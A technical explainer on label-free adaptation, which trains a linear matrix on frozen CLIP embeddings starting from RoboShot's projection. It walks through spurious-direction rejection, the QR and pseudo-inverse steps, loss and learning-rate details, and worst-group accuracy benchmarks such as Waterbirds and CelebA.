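# Label-free robustness adaptation: training a linear map on frozen embeddings to suppress spurious directions

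## Background: frozen embeddings, misleading cues and worst-group accuracy

Label-free adaptation (LFA) makes a classifier rely less on misleading cues, such as the scenery behind an animal, without retraining the large model it is built on. That pretrained model turns images or sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings, and LFA multiplies every image's embedding by a single matrix. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) introduced LFA as the trained variant of RoboShot, a method that edits embeddings by a fixed formula. The matrix is fitted to unlabelled data, and a small labelled set is used only at the end, to choose among candidate matrices.

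### How CLIP-style models classify

The best-known model of the relevant kind is OpenAI's CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each ends in a linear map into the same vector space, so photographs and sentences become vectors with the same number of entries. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training batch held N = 32,768 true pairs, which makes N² possible pairings. Training raised the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowered that of the N² − N false ones. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors after scaling each to length one.

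After that, sorting images into new classes takes no further training. The user writes a short text for each class, say "a photo of a waterbird", and the text encoder turns it into a class vector c. An image with vector x goes to the class with the largest inner product:

ŷ = argmax over classes c of ⟨x, c⟩

This is zero-shot classification. Radford and colleagues used it to reach 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 object classes. That matches the original ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on 1.28 million labelled examples. The zero-shot rule is a linear classifier whose weights come from text. Fitting the weights to labelled examples instead, while leaving the encoders unchanged, gives a linear probe. Both methods use frozen embeddings, which are the vectors a pretrained model produces when its own weights stay unchanged.

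An inner product adds up agreement along every direction in the space, whether or not the direction has anything to do with the task. Adila and colleagues illustrate the trouble with a landbird photographed over water. Take two perpendicular unit vectors, z_water and z_landbird, and treat "land" and "waterbird" as their opposites. Suppose the image is

x = 0.7 z_water + 0.3 z_landbird

and the class vectors are 0.4 z_water − 0.6 z_landbird for "waterbird" and −0.4 z_water + 0.6 z_landbird for "landbird". The inner product with "waterbird" is 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10, and with "landbird" it is −0.10, so the classifier outputs the wrong bird. The bird itself pulls the score the right way, by 0.18, and the water outweighs it. Note that the error needs water in both places: had the class vectors contained no water component, the background would have cancelled out of the comparison. In this example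 z_water is a spurious direction, one that tracks a cue correlated with the class but not part of it, and z_landbird is a useful direction.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, describe spurious correlations as "misleading heuristics that work for most training examples but do not always hold". To study them, they built Waterbirds, now the standard example. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto land or water scenes from another, so that 95% of waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

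Each combination of class and spurious attribute (here the background) defines a group. Waterbirds has four groups of very unequal size. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports that the training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A group annotation is a label that gives an image's value of the spurious attribute. Together with the class label, it determines the image's group.

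Average accuracy is the share of all images that a classifier gets right. Worst-group accuracy is the same share computed within each group separately, keeping only the lowest:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct images in g ÷ images in g)

A classifier can have high average accuracy even when its worst-group accuracy is zero. On the Waterbirds test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, a classifier that ignores the bird and uses only the background scores 50%. Sagawa and colleagues report a weighted average, in which each group counts in proportion to its share of the training set, and the same classifier scores 95% on that measure. Its worst-group accuracy is zero in both cases. Because the two averages can differ this much, average accuracies on Waterbirds from different papers are not always comparable.

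CLIP performs poorly on the worst group in Waterbirds even though it was not trained on that dataset. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, report that zero-shot classification with CLIP ResNet-50 embeddings reached 92.2% average accuracy but only 36.6% on the worst group. A linear probe trained with class labels raised the average to 93.5% but lowered worst-group accuracy to 7.9%, presumably because the labelled set contains the spurious correlation. A small two-layer network trained on the same embeddings and labels raised worst-group accuracy to 60.8%. Zhang and Ré take such results as a sign that the embeddings often contain the information needed to classify every group, and that the difficulty is extracting it. Any method that works on frozen embeddings depends on that information being present. Their network is nonlinear, however, so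 its success does not establish that a single matrix would be enough.

### The benchmarks

Seven image benchmarks recur in the literature on LFA and its rivals, and they do not all test the same thing.

Researchers created the shortcuts in Waterbirds and UrbanCars by compositing the images. Waterbirds is small, with 4,795 training images, and contains some label errors. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) corrects the labels of three landbird species, including the Western Meadowlark, that were originally labeled as waterbirds. The task in UrbanCars is to classify a car as urban or country, and there are two shortcuts, the background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), each shortcut agrees with the class with probability 0.95, independently of the other, so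 both disagree with the class in only about one training image in 400. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a ResNet-50 with ordinary training reaches 98.5% accuracy on UrbanCars images distributed like the training set, but only 20.0% on the worst of the eight groups.

BAR and BFFHQ consist of real photographs, selected so that a cue correlates with the class. *Learning from Failure* (2020) introduced BAR (Biased Action Recognition), which pairs six actions with typical places, such as climbing with rock walls and vaulting with sky. All 1,941 training images show the typical pairing, and none of the 654 evaluation images do. In later versions, such as those in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024), 1% or 5% of the training images break the pattern. BFFHQ is a collection of faces in which age and gender are correlated. *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022) reports a split of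 19,200 images for training and 1,000 each for validation and testing.

CelebA is a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs in which the spurious correlation occurs naturally. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the spurious attribute. Of the 24,267 blond people in the training set, 1,387 are men. The test set has only 180 blond men, who usually form the worst group.

PACS and VLCS mainly test how well a model handles a change of domain. PACS has 9,991 images of seven classes (including dogs, guitars and houses) in four styles: art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. VLCS has 10,725 photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people from four older image collections. The errors on these datasets don't come from a single misleading cue, so it is less obvious what a "spurious direction" would be. Adila and colleagues list 80 images in the worst group of PACS and 20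 in that of VLCS, so few that each group is presumably one class within one domain.

### What "label-free" removes and what it keeps

BAR shows why a method needs some information beyond the labelled images. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) points out that the same training images and labels could just as well define a task of recognising places instead of actions. Holding back part of the training set for validation does not help, because those images pair actions with places in the same way. Methods differ in the extra information they require.

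Methods for improving worst-group accuracy may use class labels or group annotations on the training images, the name of the spurious attribute, unlabelled images from the task, or labels on a separate validation set. Group annotations take the most work, because someone must know what the misleading cue is and then mark it in each image. Sagawa and colleagues used them in group DRO, which minimises the loss on the training group with the highest loss. With strong regularisation, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 21.3% for ordinary training under the same regularisation.

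| Method | Class labels in training | Group annotations in training | Cue named in words | Unlabelled task images | Labels for validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification | no | no | no | no | no |
| Linear probe | yes | no | no | no | usually |
| Group DRO | yes | yes | implied by the annotations | no | yes, with groups |
| RoboShot | no | no | yes | no | no |
| LFA | no | no | yes | yes | yes, as few as 100 |

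Here, "label-free" means only that LFA needs no class labels or group annotations for the training images. It still needs the class names, phrases describing misleading and useful traits, unlabelled images and a labelled validation set. On image tasks, a language model writes the phrases from only a description of the task, so the user need not know the misleading cue beforehand, but the phrases must still describe it. Class labels are enough to compute average accuracy on the validation images, but choosing the matrix with the best worst-group accuracy also requires group annotations for those images.

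### Does the problem go away with better models?

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tests whether models larger and newer than CLIP, which dates from 2021, still have its weaknesses. It covers 194 publicly available models from 16 families, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Their 24 training datasets range from 13 million to 12.8 billion samples. The study measures each model's zero-shot performance, using ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. It also computes rank correlations between each design factor and each score, where 1 means identical ordering and 0 means no relation.

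| Factor | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models generally recognize images better, but model size has almost no value for predicting worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy is also a poor predictor. Two models that scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet scored 86.4% and 31.2%, respectively, on the worst UrbanCars group.

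Correlations across a population of models mix many influences, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differ only in size. Scaling up improved ImageNet accuracy in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars, it lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on average, but the effect varied widely, with 12 comparisons positive and 13 negative. One SigLIP2 series went from 82.4% to 34.4% to 50.4% as it grew. The 26 comparisons also overlap, since they come from only 11 series. It is therefore safer to conclude that scale has no dependable effect on this benchmark than that it hurts.

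The evidence that training data matters is stronger for quantity than for curation. Accuracy correlates with data size even on UrbanCars images where both cues conflict with the class (0.54, against 0.16 for model size). On the worst UrbanCars group, models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B average 78.7%, while models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B average 54.1%. The paper attributes this gap to curation alone, which seems too strong because the two averages cover different sets of models. It also reports a cleaner comparison, between the filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B. Both score 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA the filtered data scores 81.1% and the unfiltered data 52.7%. In the seven sets of models that differ only in training data, curated and larger datasets tended to do better, so the effect is probably real but less uniform than the 25-point gap suggests.

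The study covers two bias benchmarks and no model above 3.6 billion parameters, so its results don't cover the largest proprietary systems. The best model it tested on both benchmarks was a SigLIP model, which still got about one in seven images wrong in the worst UrbanCars group. An original CLIP model of the small ViT-B/32 size, the size on which Adila and colleagues tested LFA, got 29.6% of that group right. Switching models could therefore improve accuracy a great deal. A method that repairs embeddings matters most to people who cannot switch, or who have already switched and want to remove the remaining errors.

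## Finding the directions and removing them without training

LFA starts training from the output of RoboShot, which takes spurious and useful directions from text alone. RoboShot subtracts the spurious ones from each image's embedding and strengthens the useful ones.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers used this subtraction before CLIP existed, on word embeddings, which give each word a vector and place words with similar uses close together. The vector for "she" minus the vector for "he" points roughly along whatever separates female words from male ones. In an early example, a 2015 post on the blog Bookworm titled *Rejecting the gender binary*, Ben Schmidt trained word vectors on about 14 million student reviews of teachers. He then removed from every word its component along "he" minus "she", and then its component along "man" minus "woman". This moved "guy" from the 1,826th closest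 word to "she" to about the sixth.

This operation is vector rejection. For a vector x and a direction v,

x′ = x − (⟨x, v⟩ / ⟨v, v⟩) v

The fraction measures how much of v is in x. Subtracting that much of v leaves a vector x′ perpendicular to v, so ⟨x′, v⟩ = 0.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, independently developed a more careful version. Single word pairs are noisy, since "man" is also a verb and an exclamation, so they took the differences of ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and used principal component analysis to find the one direction that accounts for most of the variation in them. They removed that direction from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescaled the results to length one, but left the gender component in words like "grandmother". Crowd workers judged 19% of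 the embedding's top 150 "she"–"he" analogies to be stereotyped before the edit and 6% after.

The same paper contains a forerunner of LFA. Instead of applying a fixed formula, its "soften" variant learns a d × d matrix T, where d is the number of entries in each vector, by minimising

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

Here W holds all the word vectors, N the vectors of the neutral words and B the gender direction. The first term penalises changes to the inner products between words. The second penalises any remaining alignment between the neutral words and the gender direction, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. With the λ that Bolukbasi and colleagues chose, this variant removed less gender bias than plain rejection did.

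Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, applied rejection to CLIP. They wrote prompts describing the spurious attribute by hand, put the prompts' embeddings in the columns of a matrix A, and multiplied the class vectors by

P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

which removes every direction that the columns of A span. RoboShot edits the images instead of the class vectors, but this matters less than it seems. P₀ is symmetric, so ⟨x, P₀c⟩ = ⟨P₀x, c⟩, and the scores come out the same either way unless someone rescales the class vectors afterwards.

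The quality of the directions matters more. A few prompts give only a rough estimate of an attribute, and plain projection sometimes made results worse. On CelebA with CLIP ResNet-50, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 75.9% to 61.4%. Chuang and colleagues added a calibration step that uses pairs of prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". The two prompts should have nearly the same embedding once gender is removed, so the step adjusts P₀, again by a closed formula, to shrink the difference between them. This raised worst-group accuracy to 82.2%.

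### Asking a language model for the directions

In all of this earlier work, a person has to name the cue. Adila and colleagues used a language model instead. For Waterbirds, they asked it "What are the biased/spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds?" A typical answer contrasts "water background" with "land background". They also asked about the birds' true characteristics, which produces pairs such as "short beak" and "long beak".

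The exact wording of the prompt probably matters. They prompted ChatGPT for "the true visual differences between [classes]". Without the word "visual", a correct answer would be that waterbirds live near water, which the classifier should ignore. For GPT-2, an early model that only continues text, they used sentence openings such as "[class] typically" to draw out spurious traits.

Each pair of answers s¹ and s² then becomes one direction. With g as the text encoder of the CLIP-style model,

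v = (g(s¹) − g(s²)) / ‖g(s¹) − g(s²)‖

The subtraction cancels much of what the phrases share, here the idea of a background, and leaves the contrast between water and land. RoboShot computes useful directions u in the same way from the true differences. It doesn't require matching each phrase to a class. Swapping the phrases only reverses the sign of v, which cancels because v appears twice in the numerator of the rejection formula.

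Directions made this way are guesses. Adila's blog post on the method, *RoboShot*, describes them as a proxy for the true harmful and helpful components, which nobody can observe directly. Nothing checks whether CLIP relies on the cue that the language model named, or whether the list of cues is complete. The language model answers from general knowledge about the classes. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) points out that this gives it little basis for identifying a shortcut that exists only in the dataset, like the second object in UrbanCars.

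The method is less automated for text classification. On two datasets of toxic comments, Adila and colleagues built the spurious directions from the demographic groups already annotated in the data. They also left out the useful directions on all their text tasks, because harmful and helpful traits are harder to tell apart in text.

### Making the directions perpendicular

A language model asked for several differences will often give overlapping ones, and removing overlapping directions one after another can restore part of a direction already removed. Take two unit vectors v₁ and v₂ with inner product ρ. Suppose that after rejecting v₁, x has no component along v₁ but still has a component t along v₂. Rejecting v₂ subtracts t·v₂, which has a component ρt along v₁, so x ends up with a component of −ρt along v₁. Mertia and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.58 between text directions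 for the two UrbanCars cues, which would make the restored component −0.58t. Schmidt's two-step removal of gender leaves the same kind of residue.

RoboShot avoids this with a QR decomposition. It puts the spurious directions in the columns of a matrix and factors that matrix into Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length one, and R, a triangular matrix that holds the coefficients for rebuilding the originals from Q. The method then uses only Q. Its first column is the first direction, up to sign. Each later column is what remains of the corresponding direction after rejecting all the earlier ones, rescaled to length one. Because Q spans the same subspace as the original directions, rejecting its columns one by one, in any order, removes all of those directions completely. The useful directions go through a separate decomposition, so the useful basis need not be perpendicular to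 the spurious one.

Overlap does more damage when amplifying useful directions than when removing spurious ones. Amplifying a direction doubles the embedding's component along it, so amplifying ten near-copies of one direction multiplies that component by about 1,000. Tasks with many classes are most at risk because RoboShot pairs answers across classes, and seven classes make 21 pairs. Adila and colleagues' tests without QR are consistent with this explanation: amplification failed on the multi-class image tasks but not on the two-class ones.

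QR also has a weakness: it rescales every column to length one, however little was left of it beforehand. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the remainder of the second has length 0.14, and rescaling enlarges it about sevenfold. That remainder may reflect little more than a difference in wording, yet RoboShot removes or doubles an embedding's full component along it. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only the strongest principal component, which was enough because all ten of their word pairs described gender. A language model may name several unrelated cues, which one component could not cover.

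### Editing an embedding

With both bases in hand, RoboShot takes an image's embedding x and runs through the spurious vectors v¹, …, v^S, applying two operations for each:

x ← x − (⟨x, vʲ⟩ / ⟨vʲ, vʲ⟩) vʲ

x ← x / ‖x‖

It then runs through the useful vectors u¹, …, u^R, adding where it previously subtracted:

x ← x + (⟨x, uᵏ⟩ / ⟨uᵏ, uᵏ⟩) uᵏ

Zero-shot classification then uses the result in place of the original embedding.

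Adila and colleagues work this through for the landbird photographed over water, x = 0.7 z_water + 0.3 z_landbird, which the unedited classifier takes for a waterbird. Suppose that the language model's answers have produced one spurious and one useful direction, both slightly impure:

v = 0.9 z_water + 0.1 z_landbird

u = 0.1 z_water + 0.9 z_landbird

These vectors do not have length one, so the denominators in the formulas matter. The calculation leaves out renormalisation.

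For the rejection, ⟨x, v⟩ = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 and ⟨v, v⟩ = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The ratio is 0.8049, and subtracting 0.8049 v from x gives

x′ = −0.0244 z_water + 0.2195 z_landbird

The score for "waterbird" is now 0.4 × (−0.0244) − 0.6 × 0.2195 = −0.1415, and the score for "landbird" is 0.1415, so the prediction is correct.

For the amplification, ⟨x′, u⟩ = 0.1951 and ⟨u, u⟩ is again 0.82, so the ratio is 0.2380. Adding 0.2380 u gives −0.0006 z_water + 0.4337 z_landbird.

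| Stage | Water | Landbird | Score for "waterbird" | Score for "landbird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| After rejecting v | −0.0244 | 0.2195 | −0.1415 | 0.1415 |
| After amplifying u | −0.0006 | 0.4337 | −0.2604 | 0.2604 |

Rejection removes almost all of the water, but it also removes about a quarter of the bird, because v contained some landbird. For a landbird over water with a units of water and b units of landbird, the original classifier errs whenever a is more than 1.5 times b. After rejection, it errs only when a is more than nine times b, where nine is the ratio of water to landbird in v. A purer v would therefore let the edit tolerate more background.

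The table makes amplification look more useful than it is in this example. With only two dimensions, rejecting v leaves every image on a single line, and the predicted class depends on which side of zero the image falls. Amplifying u stretches the line without moving any image across zero, so it can widen the margin but can't correct an error. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, most of them unrelated to birds or backgrounds, so doubling the useful part changes its weight relative to everything else and can change a prediction.

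Rejection also lowers the correct class's score on images whose background was helping. A waterbird on water, with the embedding 0.7 z_water − 0.3 z_landbird, originally scores 0.46 for "waterbird". After rejecting v, it scores 0.24. The answer is still right, but an image with a fainter bird or other confusing content could now be misclassified. Adila and colleagues found that removing the spurious directions from real embeddings increased the margin on images whose background conflicts with the class and reduced it on images whose background agrees. Whether average accuracy rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

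The aim is to make the spurious components of the embeddings small compared with the useful ones. This is a weaker goal than removing every trace of the cue, as in removing gender from a word.

### The whole edit as one matrix

Let V be the matrix whose columns are the perpendicular, length-one spurious vectors, and U the same for the useful ones. Rejecting one vector vʲ amounts to multiplying x by I − vʲ(vʲ)ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Because the vectors are perpendicular, the cross terms vanish when these factors multiply together, and the whole series of rejections becomes I − VVᵀ. In the same way the amplifications become I + UUᵀ. Without renormalisation, then, RoboShot is the linear map

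M = (I + UUᵀ)(I − VVᵀ)

The factor on the right acts first. With renormalisation, the output is Mx / ‖(I − VVᵀ)x‖, provided that rejection does not reduce x to zero. The denominator is positive and differs between images, but it divides all of an image's class scores by the same amount, so their order does not change. M therefore gives the same predictions as the full algorithm, although a single matrix may not reproduce the rescaled embeddings.

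When the two bases are perpendicular to each other, M multiplies spurious components by 0, useful components by 2 and everything else by 1. M is not strictly a projection, because applying a projection twice has the same effect as applying it once, while applying M twice multiplies the useful components by 4. M also has no inverse, because it gives the same embedding to two images that differ only along a spurious direction, and no later step can distinguish them.

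The bases are rarely perpendicular to each other in practice, and multiplying out the product shows what changes:

M = I − VVᵀ + UUᵀ − UUᵀVVᵀ

The last term disappears only if UᵀV = 0. When the bases overlap, amplification puts back part of what rejection removed. In the worked example, the vector's inner product with v was zero after rejection and 0.043 after amplification. This did no harm there only because, with the particular impurities in u and v, it happened to bring the true water component closer to zero.

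Overlap can also destroy the useful signal. If a useful direction lies entirely inside the spurious subspace, rejection removes it and leaves nothing for amplification to double. If u = v, M reduces to I − vvᵀ, the same map as if the language model had named no useful trait. Adila and colleagues saw something close to this with ALIGN, another image-text model, whose text encoder gave barely distinguishable vectors for the harmful and helpful traits in Waterbirds.

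M also fixes the strength of every edit in advance, without using the images in the task. It treats a direction that the language model produced by mistake the same as the one that causes most of the errors. LFA keeps the same directions but trains the matrix on unlabelled images.

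## Training the matrix: starting point, loss and procedure

LFA was a late addition to RoboShot. Adila, Shin and colleagues first described RoboShot in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models With Foundation Models* (2023), and they listed no trained variant among their contributions. They considered an adjustable factor, ν, that would multiply whatever RoboShot adds along each useful direction. Tuning ν would take labelled examples, so they left it out, which is equivalent to setting ν = 1. The version they presented at ICLR in 2024 accepts a few labels and makes every entry of the matrix Π adjustable. For CLIP ViT-B/32, whose embeddings have d = 512 entries, Π has 512² = 262,144 entries.

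LFA does not change CLIP's weights, although Adila and colleagues call it the "finetuning version" of RoboShot on their conference poster. The image encoder runs once per image, and training uses only the stored embeddings.

### What the method takes in

LFA needs four things:

- the embeddings of N unlabelled training images, as the columns of a d × N matrix X
- the spurious directions v¹, …, v^S and the useful directions u¹, …, u^R from RoboShot
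- the class vectors
- a labelled validation set, which can have as few as 100 examples

Only the first two affect the training steps. The idea of learning a new feature space on top of frozen embeddings comes from Project and Probe (Chen et al., 2023), which learns its features from labelled data.

Adila and colleagues used the standard training, validation and test splits for Waterbirds and CelebA. They split PACS and VLCS randomly into 70% training, 20% test and 10% validation images, which gives about 7,000 training images for PACS and about 7,500 for VLCS.

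### The loss

For one image with embedding x, the loss is

L(Πx) = (1/S) Σⱼ ⟨Πx, vʲ⟩ − (1/R) Σₖ ⟨Πx, uᵏ⟩

The first term is the edited embedding's average inner product with the spurious directions, and the second is its average inner product with the useful ones. Training minimises the mean of L over the unlabelled images. Dividing by S and R gives the two sets equal weight, even if the language model generated ten spurious differences and only two useful ones.

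In the worked example for RoboShot, the landbird photographed over water has ⟨x, v⟩ = 0.66 and ⟨x, u⟩ = 0.34 before any edit, so the loss is 0.32. After RoboShot's rejection and amplification, the inner products are 0.043 and 0.390, and the loss is −0.347. A matrix that shrank the water component or stretched the landbird component more than this would lower the loss further.

Unlike the loss in Bolukbasi and colleagues' "soften" variant, LFA's loss has no lower bound and no term that keeps Π near its starting point. It also depends on the sign of v, which does not affect RoboShot. A lower ⟨Πx, v⟩ means less water if "water background" came first when v was computed, and less land if "land background" came first.

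The gradient is simple enough to write out. If x̄ is the mean embedding of a batch of images, v̄ the mean of the spurious directions and ū the mean of the useful ones, then the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to Π is

(v̄ − ū) x̄ᵀ

Each training step subtracts a small multiple of this d × d matrix from Π.

### Starting from RoboShot

Training starts from a matrix that imitates RoboShot. Adila and colleagues apply RoboShot to every column of X, call the result X_proj, and set

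Π₀ = X_proj X†

where X† is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse of X. (Their main text calls both X_proj and Π₀ the RoboShot projection matrix, but their glossary defines X_proj as the edited embeddings.)

An ordinary inverse exists only for square matrices, and X has 512 rows and one column per image. The pseudo-inverse is the standard substitute. To compute it, factor X as AΣBᵀ, where A and B have perpendicular columns of length one and Σ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, the singular values. Then

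X† = BΣ⁻¹Aᵀ

Multiplying X_proj by X† solves a least-squares problem. Suppose the goal is the matrix Π whose outputs lie as close as possible to RoboShot's, meaning the one that minimises

‖ΠX − X_proj‖² = Σᵢ ‖Πxᵢ − xᵢ,proj‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives ΠXXᵀ = X_proj Xᵀ. If the images span all d dimensions, XXᵀ is invertible, X† equals Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, and the only solution is Π = X_proj X†. Otherwise, many matrices fit equally well, and X_proj X† is the one with the smallest sum of squared entries.

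How closely Π₀ matches RoboShot depends on renormalisation and on the number of images. Without renormalisation, RoboShot is the linear map M = (I + UUᵀ)(I − VVᵀ), so X_proj = MX and

Π₀ = M X X†

When the images span the space, XX† is the identity and Π₀ is exactly M.

With renormalisation, the divisor ‖(I − VVᵀ)x‖ varies from image to image, so the least-squares fit is a compromise. For unit-length embeddings with spurious components between 0.1 and 0.3, the divisor ranges from 0.954 to 0.995, so the fit should be close. The compromise also means that Π₀, unlike M, may not remove the spurious directions completely, so the background can again have a small influence on the prediction.

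Having too few images is a more serious problem. When N is smaller than d, XX† is a projection onto the span of the training embeddings rather than the identity, and Π₀ sends any component orthogonal to that span to zero. With 100 images and 512 dimensions, at least 412 dimensions are lost. Training cannot restore them, because every gradient has x̄ᵀ as its right-hand factor and x̄ lies in the span.

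As an extreme case of this harm in the two-dimensional bird example, suppose the only unlabelled image is the landbird over water. Π₀ then reproduces RoboShot's output for that image perfectly, but it responds to only one direction, a mixture of water and landbird. Given a waterbird on water, 0.7 z_water − 0.3 z_landbird, it keeps only the component along the first image, which is 0.69 times that image. The output is therefore 0.69 times the first image's output, or about 0.30 z_landbird, and the prediction is "landbird". Unedited CLIP and RoboShot both classify the waterbird correctly.

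All four LFA benchmarks have thousands of training images, so the image embeddings can span the 512 dimensions. Someone with only a few hundred unlabelled images would do better to skip the pseudo-inverse and compute M directly from U and V, which requires no images. The pseudo-inverse is more general because it needs only embeddings from before and after an edit, so it would work even for an edit with no convenient formula.

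### The training loop

In the published algorithm, each epoch replaces Π with the "argmin" of the expected loss. This cannot be literal, since the loss has no minimum and the expression contains the old matrix instead of the one to be chosen. The appendix of Adila and colleagues makes the procedure clear: they used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes one small step per batch, for at most 300 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. They then chose a model by its validation performance. In outline:

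```
X_proj ← RoboShot applied to each column of X
Π₀ ← X_proj · pseudo-inverse(X)

for each learning rate η and batch size b:
    Π ← Π₀
    for up to 300 epochs:
        for each batch of b unlabelled images:
            L ← batch mean of [mean_j ⟨Πx, vʲ⟩ − mean_k ⟨Πx, uᵏ⟩]
            Π ← Π − η · gradient of L
        measure accuracy of Π on the labelled validation set

return the Π with the best validation result
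```

The "maximum" of 300 epochs suggests that the validation set is checked after every epoch, though the appendix doesn't say so. It is also unclear how reliably the right matrix can be chosen using 100 labels.

The classifier uses the chosen matrix Π to assign an image to the class with the largest ⟨Πx, c⟩. Since ⟨Πx, c⟩ = ⟨x, Πᵀc⟩, a user can multiply the class vectors by Πᵀ once and then classify new images with the same amount of computation as without Π. For two classes, the 262,144 trained entries affect predictions only through one vector of 512 numbers, Πᵀ(c¹ − c⁰).

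Adila and colleagues ran the procedure with five random seeds on two NVIDIA RTX A4000 graphics cards. This is much more hardware than the job needs, because at 32-bit precision Π takes up about one megabyte and the embeddings of CelebA's 162,770 training images take up about a third of a gigabyte.

### Learning rates and how far the matrix can move

The hyperparameter table in the appendix has its column headings swapped, with "Batch size" above numbers such as 1.5e⁻⁸ and "Learning rate" above 16, 32 and 64. The e⁻⁸ probably means 10⁻⁸, because the learning rates for every dataset are then listed from smallest to largest. It could instead mean the mathematical constant e to the power −8, about 0.0003, which would be a much more ordinary learning rate, but the lists for CelebA, PACS and VLCS would then be out of order.

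So the learning rates do seem to be tiny, and they limit how far Π can move. If embeddings and directions have length one, the loss is averaged over the batch, and SGD uses no momentum, then v̄ − ū has length at most 2 and x̄ has length at most 1. Each step therefore changes Π by at most 2η, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to its entries. The last column below multiplies that limit by the number of steps in 300 epochs, using the highest learning rate and the smallest batch size, 16.

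| Dataset | Learning rates tried | Training images | Most that Π can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, 5 × 10⁻⁸, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4,795 | 0.045 |
| CelebA | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹, 1 × 10⁻⁸, 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 162,770 | 0.15 |
| PACS | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, 5 × 10⁻⁹, 7.5 × 10⁻⁹, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | about 7,000 | 0.004 |
| VLCS | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, 5 × 10⁻⁹, 7.5 × 10⁻⁹, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | about 7,500 | 0.004 |

These distances are small. On VLCS, training could move an image's embedding, which starts with length one, by at most 0.004. That could change the prediction only for images very close to the boundary between two classes. Yet Adila and colleagues report that average accuracy on VLCS rose from 74.1% with RoboShot to 76.3% with LFA, a difference of about 47 of some 2,100 test images. It's possible that so many images were that close to a boundary, but I would not expect it from these settings alone.

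One of the assumptions may be wrong. CLIP's raw embeddings are longer than one unless the user rescales them, and summing the loss over the batch instead of averaging it would make each step at least 16 times larger. The training may also have used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Adila and colleagues write that they used PyTorch's default, which is zero for SGD, but the common choice of 0.9 would let Π move about ten times as far. Part of the gain could also come from the small differences between Π₀ and RoboShot or from the random splits of VLCS, rather than from the training.

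### Would another starting point do?

Adila and colleagues write that starting from RoboShot's matrix M gave the best results, but they report no comparison with other starting points. Their claim is plausible because the training steps are small. The obvious alternative is the identity matrix, which leaves every embedding unchanged, so training would start from ordinary zero-shot classification. With one spurious and one useful direction, perpendicular to each other, the distance from the identity to M is √2, or about 1.4. Under the assumptions above, training on Waterbirds could cover at most 0.045 of that distance. Higher learning rates would let training move further, and a fair comparison would tune them separately for each starting point.

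A random matrix would be a much worse starting point. It would scramble the match between images and texts that CLIP learned, so predictions would begin at about chance level. Training would not restore the match, because the loss contains neither the class vectors nor any labels. Its gradient concerns only the average spurious and useful directions, so everything else CLIP learned about birds or faces would stay scrambled.

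Most of the final matrix therefore comes from its starting point, Π₀, and LFA is better understood as an adjustment to RoboShot than as a separate way of finding a matrix. Evaluating Π₀ on the same splits, with no training steps, would be a useful baseline because it would separate the effect of the loss from that of the least-squares fit.

### Details that a reproduction has to settle

Adila and colleagues' written description leaves several choices to their public code repository, SprocketLab/roboshot. The most important is whether training rescales Πx to length one before computing the loss, which the published formula does not do. Rescaling would not change the predictions of a given matrix, but it would change training a great deal, because the loss could never fall below −2 and stretching the whole embedding would no longer lower it.

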